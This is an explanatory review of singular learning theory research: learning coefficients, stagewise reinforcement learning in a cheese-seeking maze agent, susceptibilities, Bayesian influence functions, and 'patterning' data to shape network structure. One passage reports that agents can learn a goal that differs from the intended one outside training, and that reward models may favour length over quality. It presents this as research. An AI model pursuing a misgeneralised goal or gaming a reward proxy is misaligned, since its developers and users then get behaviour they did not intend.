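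Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. It is fair to say that developers currently work largely through data, although in reinforcement learning the model's own actions produce much of that data, as the authors acknowledge. The claim that structure determines behaviour is nearly true by definition, since a network's outputs on new inputs depend on its parameters. It is harder to establish that researchers can identify the relevant structure and measure it before the network receives those inputs.

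The danger depends on gradient descent behaving like the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that training does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. Their main evidence is a 2025 study in which Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to learn linear rules from examples. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to one that had memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated LLC. This order fits the theory, but the simpler solution was also the one that generalised, so simplicity alone does not make a solution dangerous.

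The paper also responds to two opposing views. The first is that trial and error will continue to be enough, as it has been for most of machine learning. The paper argues in reply that engineers built the first steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics once they pushed pressures and temperatures to extremes. The second is that the relation between data and structure is too complicated to understand. In response, the paper cites recent successes in interpretability, while granting that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach. The disagreement depends largely on how far from their training conditions future systems will operate. If developers can test a system in nearly every situation it will encounter, they have much less need for a theory of its structure.

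The paper recommends, among other directions, developing a science of using data to write chosen patterns into models. It already calls this "patterning" but offers no method for it.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward that the policy earns. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended Watanabe's formula to this setting by putting regret in the place of loss:

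$$F_n(U) = nG_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $n$ is now the number of episodes and $G_n$ is the regret estimated from them. An agent's episodes come from many earlier versions of its policy, so the estimate weights each episode by how much more or less likely the current policy would have made it.

A policy with higher regret can therefore have more posterior weight than a better one if it is simple enough. This happens when

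$$\lambda_{\text{better}} - \lambda_{\text{simpler}} > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\big(G_{\text{simpler}} - G_{\text{better}}\big).$$

The proof requires that no episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if actions have fixed outcomes and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it often fails in games of chance, where a lucky episode can exceed this expected reward. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance.

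The team tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The agent was a convolutional network with 15 layers, and there were only 14,520 possible situations, so the researchers could calculate its regret exactly. Training went through three phases:

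| Phase | What the agent does | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

These figures come from 25 training runs. At each transition, regret dropped and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. If the estimates are accurate and the policies of phases 2 and 3 differed in regret by 0.01, the posterior would put more weight on the simpler policy until the data included about 250,000 episodes.

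If the researchers had stopped training in phase 2, the agent would often have reached the cheese while heading for the corner. Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training and differs from it elsewhere. They suggest that reward models may similarly come to prefer long answers or lists, because length is a simpler pattern than quality and gives almost the same loss on the preference data.

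The experiment confirms the order of the phases but not their timing. Doubling all the rewards doubles the regret without changing which policy is best, so the predicted switching point depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. The researchers fitted a formula that closely matches when phase 2 begins. It uses the share of random cheese positions and the agent's discount rate (how much less it values later rewards), but not the LLC. Changing these two quantities could also remove phase 2. In two of the twelve settings they tried, every agent went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

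During phase 3, the policy and its regret stayed nearly constant while the estimated LLC slowly fell, so gradient descent was apparently moving towards simpler ways of representing the same behaviour. This bears more directly on internal model selection than most of the other training studies, which follow a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Here accuracy stayed nearly fixed, as it must when patterning is used to choose between rules that fit the data equally well.

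### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

The staircases may have an explanation that doesn't involve the posterior. Chen and colleagues point out that gradient descent in deep linear networks has long been known to pass a series of saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum, each with lower loss and higher complexity than the last. The training set in their own experiment also stayed at 1,000 examples, so the posterior didn't change while the network went through its stages. Comparing those stages to changes in the posterior means treating training steps as additional data, which is only an analogy. Growing complexity during training is therefore weak evidence that gradient descent follows the posterior.

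Theory gives some reasons to expect a connection between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent with a constant step size first moves to an optimum and then keeps bouncing around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of its positions approximates the posterior. This result describes behaviour near one solution and does not predict which of two solutions a run will reach. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) goes further by making the strong assumption that the noise from random batches is equally strong in every direction and at every point. Gradient descent would then sample from the posterior and reach each minimum in proportion to its share of the posterior.

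Singular networks violate this condition in directions where changing the weights leaves the network's output the same on every input. The gradient in these directions is zero for every example, so random batches add no noise there. SGLD adds noise in all directions and so spreads out along these ones, but ordinary gradient descent has neither a gradient nor noise to move it along them. These directions matter most because the size of the regions where the output stays the same gives a simple solution its posterior weight.

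Chris Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with Bayesian learning directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For a range of standard networks and datasets, they estimated how often gradient descent arrives at a particular function and how probable that function is under the posterior, counting only functions that make no errors on the training set. The two probabilities correlated strongly. They concluded that gradient descent behaves to a first approximation like a Bayesian learner, and that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the network rather than the training method. They also found smaller differences that depend on the optimiser.

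This is the most relevant evidence for patterning, since every function in the comparison fits the training data perfectly. It is still far from direct evidence, because the study compares the probabilities of functions without estimating LLCs, and large language models do not reach zero error on their training text. A correlation across functions is also not enough for patterning, which requires gradient descent to reach a solution more often when a change in the data makes that solution more probable under the posterior.

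Lau and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, on the same pictures with different training settings. Most runs reached a training loss of almost zero. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to solutions with lower estimated LLCs and better test accuracy. It is encouraging that stronger noise in training favoured simpler solutions. But step size and batch size affected the solutions, even though the posterior for a given dataset does not depend on them. A developer who tries to shift a network from one solution to another by changing the data may therefore get a different result after changing the optimiser.

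By January 2026 it was still unsettled how the posterior relates to gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues call this an open challenge and use the theory as a source of predictions to test. That is a sensible way to use it, and it makes the direct test of patterning more important. If researchers retrain a network on data chosen with the theory and the intended solution appears more often, they have learned something useful even without a proof that gradient descent samples from the posterior.

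### Simplicity and circular explanations

Joar Skalse raised a different objection in a 2023 forum post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Researchers had observed that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and some hoped the theory would explain why. Skalse objected that a bias toward low learning coefficients cannot explain this on its own. The learning coefficient measures what is simple for a given network, so saying that the network tends to learn what is simple for it is close to a tautology. An explanation would also have to show why the functions that are simple for a neural network are simple in some independent sense.

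Lau and colleagues accepted the point in a reply appended to their paper. They distinguish complexity relative to a model from the complexity of the task itself, and their one-parameter model that favours a random lookup table shows how much the two can differ. They expect closer agreement in real networks because the parameters there seem to act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They offer this as an intuition and a direction for research, without proof.

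Skalse's objection weakens the theory as an explanation of why deep learning works so well. It matters less for patterning, which does not require the preferred solution to be simple by human standards. Researchers can test the prediction that training favours the solution with the lower LLC by estimating the LLC of each competing solution. They cannot replace this measurement with their own judgement of which rule is simpler, so they have to train networks with both rules and compare them.

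### Sharp transitions in larger networks

Researchers have also doubted whether the jumps seen in toy models occur in networks of practical size. In the 18-parameter model, the loss drops suddenly when one polygon replaces another. A language model learns thousands of patterns at different times, and many small jumps could add up to a smooth curve. Hoogland and colleagues expected larger models to change more gradually, with only brief pauses between changes. Even in their 3-million-parameter model, they located the stages by smoothing the LLC curve and finding where it was nearly flat, which is a less clear signal than a sudden jump.

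The theory predicts a sharp transition when two well-separated solutions compete and the leading terms of the free energy outweigh the terms it neglects, but it does not guarantee that transitions will be sharp in general. Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can delay a transition or remove it, and they treat the size of the neglected terms as an empirical question.

Patterning depends less on sharp transitions than one might expect from the early research. It uses measurements around one trained network to calculate the effect of a small change in the data, and this works best when the network responds smoothly. Near a sharp transition, a small change in the data could move the posterior to a different solution, which would be hard to predict from measurements around the old one.

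## Susceptibilities: measuring how data shapes a network's parts

A susceptibility is the rate at which some property of a system changes when a small outside influence acts on it. Physicists measure susceptibilities in magnets to learn about structure they cannot see directly. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. Here the outside influence is a small shift in the training data, and the property belongs to one part of the network, such as an attention head. Retraining the network for every possible shift would take far too much computation, but a theorem from physics lets researchers estimate all these rates from a single trained network.

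### A wall inside a magnet

The Ising model is a simplified magnet, a grid of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the spins favour low energy. At low $\beta$ the spins point in random directions. Above a critical value of about 0.44, most of them point the same way. A weak magnetic field on one spin tips it towards +1, and that spin then tips its neighbours. The effect fades with distance. The susceptibility of a region to this field is the rate at which the region's total spin rises as the field increases from zero.

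Physicists can find this rate without applying the field. Heat makes the spins fluctuate anyway, and a region that would respond to a field on a given spin already tends to fluctuate along with that spin. By the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, the rate equals $\beta$ times the covariance between the spin and the region's total in the undisturbed magnet. (The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. It is positive if they tend to rise together.)

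Elliott and Murfet used such covariances to detect a wall inside a simulated magnet. They built the wall by disabling every spin but one in a middle column of a 20-by-20 grid, which left a one-site gap connecting the left and right halves. The halves also touched at the outer edges because the grid wrapped around, but that route was longer. They chose a probe spin in the left half and drew 20,000 samples of the grid at each temperature. At a $\beta$ of about 0.35, the probe's covariance with the left half was more than 25 times its covariance with the right half.

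The contrast depended on the temperature. When $\beta$ was 0.2 or less, the spins were nearly independent, so both covariances were small. When $\beta$ was close to 0.44, correlations extended across the gap and the ratio fell towards 1. Researchers who sample a network's parameters also have to choose a temperature, and a poor choice could hide structure in the same way.

In another grid, Elliott and Murfet put a wall between the upper right and lower right regions and left both open to the region on the left. They placed two probes in each region and measured these approximate covariances at a $\beta$ of 0.44:

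| Region | Upper probe on the left | Lower probe on the left | Probes in the upper right | Probes in the lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 25–41 | 25–41 | 11–16 | 11–16 |
| Upper right | 15 | 4 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| Lower right | 3 | 13 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Someone who had never seen the grid could work out from these numbers that a barrier separates the two regions on the right and that the left region touches both. Baker and colleagues build the same kind of table for a network, with components in place of regions and tokens in place of probes.

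### Why the response equals a covariance

In a network, the parameters take the place of the spins and the loss takes the place of the energy. The field becomes a change in the data distribution. Suppose a developer replaces a small fraction $h$ of the training distribution $q$ with data from another distribution $q'$, such as computer code. The loss becomes

$$L^h(w) = L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w), \qquad \Delta L(w) = L_{q'}(w) - L(w),$$

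where $L_{q'}$ is the average loss on the new data. Let $\phi(w)$ be an observable, meaning any function of the parameters, and let $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ be its average over the posterior for the shifted data. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to the shift is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

The factor $1/(n\beta)$ only sets the scale.

The shift multiplies the posterior weight of each parameter setting by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$, so settings that do relatively well on the new data gain weight. The new average is therefore a reweighted version of the old one:

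$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}\rangle}.$$

Brackets without a subscript are averages over the original posterior. When $h$ is small, the exponential is close to $1 - n\beta h\Delta L$. Substituting this and dropping terms in $h^2$ gives

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h \approx \langle\phi\rangle - n\beta h\,\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big).$$

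The expression in parentheses is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$, so

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi, \Delta L].$$

We can check that the two sides of the formula agree in a model with one parameter. Let the loss be $w^2/2$ on the original data and $(w-1)^2/2$ on the new data, with a flat prior. The best setting for the mixture is $w = h$, and the posterior is a normal distribution around it with variance $1/(n\beta)$. If the observable is $w$ itself, its average rises at a rate of 1 as $h$ increases, so $\chi = 1/(n\beta)$. The covariance gives the same answer. Since $\Delta L = \frac{1}{2} - w$, its covariance with $w$ is minus the variance of $w$, or $-1/(n\beta)$, and the minus sign in the formula makes this positive.

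The covariance involves only the original posterior, so researchers can estimate it with SGLD, which they already use for the LLC. They record $\phi$ and the losses at each sampled setting and measure how these vary together. They can reuse the same samples for any shift in the data, because changing $q'$ changes only which losses they average.

The identity is exact for the posterior, but it predicts the result of retraining only if gradient descent responds to the data as the posterior does. The samples also stay near one solution, so they carry little information about competing solutions elsewhere in the parameter space. The same problem occurred in Elliott and Murfet's simulation of a magnet. Above the critical value, the simulation stayed in one of the two aligned states and its covariances collapsed, although the true covariances, taken over both states, are large. Elliott and Murfet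 compare this to sampling around a single trained network.

### One token and one component

Baker and colleagues apply the formula to the smallest possible shift, which gives slightly more weight to a single token $y$ after a context $x$. With $\ell_{xy}$ for the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\ \ell_{xy} - L].$$

Subtracting $L$ makes these values average to zero over the training distribution. They should average to zero because giving every token the same extra weight does not change the distribution. The susceptibility to a collection of text is the average of the values for its tokens. If half of the tokens have a value of 2 and the other half have a value of −1, the susceptibility to the collection is 0.5.

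To study a component $C$, such as an attention head, they split the parameters into those inside the component, $v$, and the rest, $u$. Their observable is

$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u - u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big].$$

The delta function $\delta$ holds every parameter outside the component at its trained value, so the observable is the rise in loss from changing the component alone. Multiplying its average by $n\beta$ gives the component's LLC. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. The comparison is loose, because $\phi_C$ is still computed from the original loss after the data have shifted. If a token constrains a component tightly, extra weight on that token holds the component's parameters closer to their trained values, so the average of $\phi_C$ falls even if the exact LLC stays the same.

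A negative susceptibility means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on the token. Baker and colleagues infer that the component helps predict the token, and say it "expresses" the token. A positive susceptibility means that damaging the component tends to make the token more probable, so they infer that the component suppresses it. They interpret the signs this way after subtracting each component's average susceptibility over the sampled tokens.

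In practice they sample twice, once varying only the component and once varying the whole network, and combine the results:

$$\hat\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\big\langle K\,(\ell_{xy} - L)\big\rangle_C + \langle K\rangle_C\,\langle \ell_{xy} - L\rangle_{\text{all}},$$

where $K = L(w) - L(w^*)$. The last factor is the same for every component, which affects how one should read their largest result.

The values form a matrix with a row for each component and a column for each token:

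$$X_{jk} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_{C_j},\ \ell_{x_k y_k} - L\big].$$

The matrix has a row for each component and a column for each token, and each entry shows how that component responds to that token. Multiplying the matrix by a small shift in the data gives the predicted change in every component. Patterning starts with a desired change in the components and solves the same equation for the data shift.

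### Influence functions

If we replace the component's observable with the loss on a second example, the same covariance measures how a training example affects the network's performance on the second. Statisticians have studied such effects since the 1970s using influence functions, which describe how a fitted model changes when one example gets more weight.

The classical calculation starts from a setting $w^*$ that minimises the total loss. If example $i$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves by some $\Delta w$ to the point where the gradient is zero again. To first order,

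$$H\,\Delta w + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*) = 0,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Solving for $\Delta w$ and multiplying by the gradient of $\phi$ gives the influence per unit of extra weight:

$$\mathrm{IF}(i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*).$$

This requires inverting the Hessian, but a singular model's Hessian has no inverse. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, all four second derivatives are 2, so the Hessian's determinant is zero, and the calculation cannot pick one point on the line $u = -v$ as the new minimum. The usual remedy, damping, adds a positive number to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. For large networks, researchers also need an approximation such as EK-FAC, which simplifies the Hessian layer by layer.

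Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single best setting with an average over the posterior near the trained network. The influence of example $i$ on example $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i, j) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j).$$

A negative value means that more weight on example $i$ would lower the average loss on example $j$. The covariance exists even when the Hessian has no inverse. In a regular model with plenty of data, its leading term is the classical influence function. With the quadratic penalty that keeps the samples near $w^*$, the leading term is the damped influence function.

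Classical and Bayesian influence can differ for examples that a network already fits perfectly. The gradient of such an example's loss is zero at $w^*$, so its classical influence is zero, but its Bayesian influence can still be substantial. If $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ both equal $w^2/2$ near the solution and the posterior is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the Bayesian influence is $-\sigma^4/2$. Extra weight on example $i$ narrows the posterior, which lowers the average loss on example $j$. This matters when two rules both answer every training example correctly, because the data can then affect the choice between them only through how tightly they constrain each solution.

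Kreer and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining a small image classifier 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures. They used each method's influence scores to predict the losses on 10,000 test pictures and measured how well the predicted ranking matched the actual one. The Bayesian version did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones. Both beat two methods that need less computation. But the scores varied substantially across five repeats of the whole experiment. Kreer and colleagues concluded that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture the effect of individual examples.

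The language-model result was worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The Bayesian version scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a simple comparison of gradients, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.13, and 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. They attribute the low score to the sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. Halving the dataset is also a much larger change than the theory covers. Even so, the result is discouraging for patterning, which relies on similar sampling to predict the effect of retraining language models.

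Other comparisons show that the covariances contain meaningful information. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the most strongly linked tokens included translations ("She" and "elle"), numbers and their spellings ("3" and "three"), and words with related meanings. For pictures, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC often ranked the same training images as most influential but sometimes gave their influence opposite signs. For a picture of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated pictures of oranges as helpful and EK-FAC rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, since oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. A developer deciding whether to add pictures of oranges would still need to know which effect is larger.

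### The induction circuit in the matrix

Baker and colleagues first computed the matrix for the two-layer language model with 3 million parameters that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The model was a good test because earlier work had already identified what many of its 16 attention heads do, including those that form the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

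In this model, the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 record which token came before each position, and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 use these records to continue a repeated sequence. Head 0:5, which attends to the current token, also feeds into the induction heads. The circuit needs both layers because a position initially contains no information about the token before it. Baker and colleagues counted a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token normally follows the first at most 5% of the time, so that the model could not predict the second token from pair frequencies alone.

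They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen text collections and ran a principal component analysis on each layer's values. This method finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. Each principal component here is a mode, a pattern in the data paired with the group of heads that responds to it.

| Principal component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Pattern in the data | Heads |
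|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | The induction circuit against all other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Mainly closing brackets | Five heads, including three known to match brackets |

In the second component, the five heads of the induction circuit have one sign and the other eleven have the opposite sign. The researchers interpret the signs to mean that the circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, with the roles reversed for word endings. Networks trained from three other random starting points also had their induction circuits on one side of this component. The eight heads in each layer can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so an exact match between the signs and the circuit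 in both layers is unlikely to be a coincidence.

This is good evidence that the matrix can recover a real circuit, although the second component accounts for less than 2% of the variance in either layer. The researchers also knew which heads to look for. Without that knowledge, they would have found a group of five heads and a list of tokens, and still had to work out the mechanism by other means. The third component is less clear, because the role of one of its heads, 1:4, is uncertain.

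Baker and colleagues interpret the dominant first component as word segmentation because it separates the beginnings of words from their ends. Their estimator may produce part of this pattern. Its last factor, which comes from varying the whole network, is the same for every head, so a token whose loss rises sharply when the network is varied gets a higher value in all heads. Word endings, repetitions and closing brackets are comparatively easy to predict, so their losses can rise further. This would give them the positive values that Baker and colleagues found, even if no head were specifically suppressing them.

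The researchers also checked that susceptibilities did not just duplicate simpler measurements. The values correlated very little with the tokens' losses or with the change in loss after ablation, which means switching off a head. A token's susceptibility also depended on its context, and could be positive in one context and negative in another.

### How the organisation develops

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. At each stage, they described every token in its context by 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. They then used UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, to place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. They compared the tokens to cells in an embryo and the susceptibilities to measurements of gene activity.

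At the end of training, the tokens form a long, thin body that the researchers call the rainbow serpent. It extends along the first principal component, and its coloured stripes correspond to kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and induction patterns. The stripes had hardly begun to form at step 900 of about 50,000, but the kinds of token separated rapidly between then and step 9,000. The body also thickened as the induction patterns moved away from the rest, which reflects the formation of the induction circuit.

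The map also showed a structure that nobody had noticed before. Spaces, newlines and similar tokens separated from the body and formed what the researchers call the spacing fin. They associate it with counting spaces, which would help a model predict indentation in code, for example. This goes further than the result of Baker and colleagues because the researchers found the fin without being told to look for it. The fin is so prominent partly because the model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many spaces that a larger vocabulary would attach to words become separate tokens.

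UMAP can distort distances and densities, so a shape on the map is weak evidence on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore also plotted the average susceptibility of each kind of token over training, and these averages showed the same separation. Four models trained from different starting points developed similar maps, so the organisation is unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, all four shared the same architecture, vocabulary and training data.

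### Clusters in Pythia-14M

A few principal components are too coarse for analysing a model with more kinds of structure. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed Pythia-14M's susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 collections of text. They first subtracted each token's average across the heads to remove the shared response that dominates the earlier results. Then they linked each token to those with the most similar responses and searched for groups with many links between their members and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters, most of them easy to describe.

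Some clusters contain different words with the same function, such as "thus" and "therefore". Others separate different uses of one token. For example, full stops belong to different clusters when they are used as decimal points, in abbreviations such as "U.S.", or after variables at the end of a sentence. The model also responds differently to asterisks that mean multiplication than to asterisks that mark emphasis in formatted text. Several clusters form linked networks, for example around the parts of web pages or blocks of code.

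Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by breaking the data distribution into patterns. In a simplified case, a full stop can precede either a capitalised word or a new line. One pattern describes the average over the two continuations, and another describes the contrast between them. If $\alpha$ labels patterns of contexts and $\beta$ now labels patterns of continuations, they show that

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

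Here $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly a pair of patterns accounts for token $y$ following context $x$, and it depends only on the data. The response $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ depends on the trained model, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. A cluster should form when many tokens share a strong pattern and the model has learned to respond to it.

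The reverse does not always hold. Two tokens can have similar susceptibilities because the model doesn't distinguish the patterns behind them. The measurement also gives only one number per head, so unrelated patterns can end up close together. Gordon and colleagues cannot calculate the patterns of real text directly, because that would require the true probability of every token in every context. So although the formula is proved, the link between a particular cluster and a particular pattern is a hypothesis.

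The researchers compared their clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, an established method. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Half of the 510 clusters matched a feature. Because sparse autoencoders analyse activations with the model's parameters fixed, while susceptibilities come from varying those parameters, agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that a cluster is an artefact of the sampler or the clustering method.

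A match shows that the two methods pick out similar text, but not that they have found the same mechanism, or any mechanism. Both could respond to something easy to see in the text, such as a closing bracket, without revealing how the model uses it. The features also came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so a match cannot show that Pythia-14M contains the same feature. Nor does a match show whether changing the amount of such text in training would change the heads that respond to it. The unmatched half of the clusters could be noise, structure that the autoencoders missed, or patterns that the two models represent differently.

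Gordon and colleagues also found that the clusters remained coherent in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that the clusters are not peculiar to one small model. The test is weaker for clusters that consist of a single token, because any model that responds to the token's identity would tend to keep them together. The test also started from the small model's clusters, so it could not reveal structure that only the larger models have learned. Baker and colleagues consider it an open question whether susceptibilities can find such structure.

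## Patterning: calculating the data change that produces a chosen effect

Wang and Murfet described patterning in January 2026, and Elliott and Murfet derived it more carefully in May. Both papers use the susceptibility matrix to solve for the data change that should produce a chosen response.

### The equation

Researchers begin with a list of observables. The posterior averages of these observables are the structural coordinates, $\mu$. The posterior depends on the data distribution, so the coordinates do too, and a small change in the data changes them by

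$$d\mu = \chi\,dh.$$

Here $dh$ lists the change in each training example's weight. The symbol $\chi$ now stands for the whole susceptibility matrix, with a row for each observable and a column for each example. The result, $d\mu$, lists the change in each coordinate. A coordinate's change is the sum, over all examples, of each example's change in weight times its susceptibility for that coordinate.

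This version leaves out the constant $n\beta$, which affects the size of the answer but not its direction. Elliott and Murfet write $d\mu = n\beta\,\chi\,dq$, where $dq$ is the change in each example's share of the distribution. The entries of $dq$ sum to zero because the shares always sum to 1.

Now suppose $d\mu$ is a chosen target and $dh$ is unknown. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many data changes give the same predicted response. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. This is sensible because the prediction is most reliable for small changes.

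To find it, split any candidate into a combination of the rows of $\chi$ and a remainder at right angles to every row. The remainder produces no response and only makes the change larger, so the smallest solution has none. It must therefore have the form $dh = \chi^{\top}c$, where $c$ holds one coefficient per observable. Substituting this into the equation gives $\chi\chi^{\top}c = d\mu$, and so

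$$dh = \chi^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}\,d\mu = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu.$$

The matrix $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of $\chi$. The middle expression requires that no row of $\chi$ be a linear combination of the others, but the pseudo-inverse always exists. If no data change can reach the target, the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest change whose response is as close to the target as possible. Wang and Murfet call $dh = \chi^{\dagger}d\mu$ the fundamental equation of patterning.

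### A worked example

Take two observables and three training examples, with

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d\mu = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ +1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

More weight on the first example raises both coordinates. More weight on the second example lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. More weight on the third example lowers only the second coordinate. The target is to lower the first coordinate by 1 and raise the second by 1.

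The product $\chi\chi^{\top}$ has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the two coefficients are $-1/2$ and $+1/6$:

$$dh = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1, 1, -2) = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\ +\tfrac{2}{3},\ -\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

Multiplying back confirms the answer. The first coordinate changes by $-\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3} = -1$, and the second by $-\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} = +1$.

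Each row of $\chi$ sums to zero, so adding the same weight to every example has no effect. The smallest solution includes no such uniform change, which is why its three numbers sum to zero. Putting an extra weight of 1 on the second example alone, $(0, 1, 0)$, would give the same response, because it equals the calculated answer with $1/3$ added to every entry. However, its sum of squares is 1 instead of $2/3$.

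Wang and colleagues write in their reward-model paper that, in general, examples whose responses align with the target gain weight, those that oppose it lose weight, and those at right angles to it keep the same weight. This holds only after the factor $(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}$ has corrected for the scales of the observables and the correlations between them. Before that correction, the first example's column, $(1, 1)$, is at right angles to the target, yet the example loses a third of a unit of weight.

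To retrain a network, researchers turn the answer into weights on the loss,

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the calculated number for example $j$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. A strength of 0.3 gives the three examples weights of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9. A strength of 3 gives 0, 3 and 0, and anything higher makes the first and third weights negative. The equation allows this because it deals only with directions of change, but no data distribution contains an example a negative number of times. The theory also doesn't say how large $\alpha$ should be, so researchers tune it by trial.

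### Modes, weak and strong

The singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into modes:

$$\chi = \sum_{a} \sigma_a\,u_a v_a^{\top}.$$

In each mode, $v_a$ is a pattern in the data, $u_a$ is the combination of observables that responds to it, and $\sigma_a$ is the strength of the coupling. The patterns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the responses. Changing the data along $v_a$ therefore changes the coordinates by $\sigma_a u_a$ and affects no other mode. In these terms the solution is

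$$dh = \sum_{a:\ \sigma_a > 0} \frac{u_a \cdot d\mu}{\sigma_a}\,v_a.$$

Researchers measure how much of the target lies along each $u_a$, divide by the coupling strength, and add that amount of the paired data pattern. If the target lies along a single mode, all other terms are zero. In the worked example, the two rows are at right angles, so each observable has its own mode. Raising the first coordinate by 1 and leaving the second unchanged takes the data change $(\frac{1}{2}, -\frac{1}{2}, 0)$, a multiple of the first row.

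Wang and Murfet's treatment of the induction circuit is an example. Baker and colleagues had found that the second mode of the small language model's matrix pairs induction patterns with the induction circuit. When the target is $u_2$ or $-u_2$, the data weights follow $v_2$ or $-v_2$, respectively. This mode has opposite effects on the circuit and the other heads, so a target that strengthened the circuit without affecting the other heads would also have components along other modes.

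Because the calculation divides by $\sigma_a$, weakly coupled modes require larger data changes. In the original small language model, the first mode accounts for 95.75% of the variance in the susceptibilities of the 16 heads, the second for 2.24% and the fifth for 0.24%. Variance is proportional to $\sigma_a^2$, so a change of a given size requires a data change about 6.5 times as large along the second mode as along the first, and about 20 times as large along the fifth.

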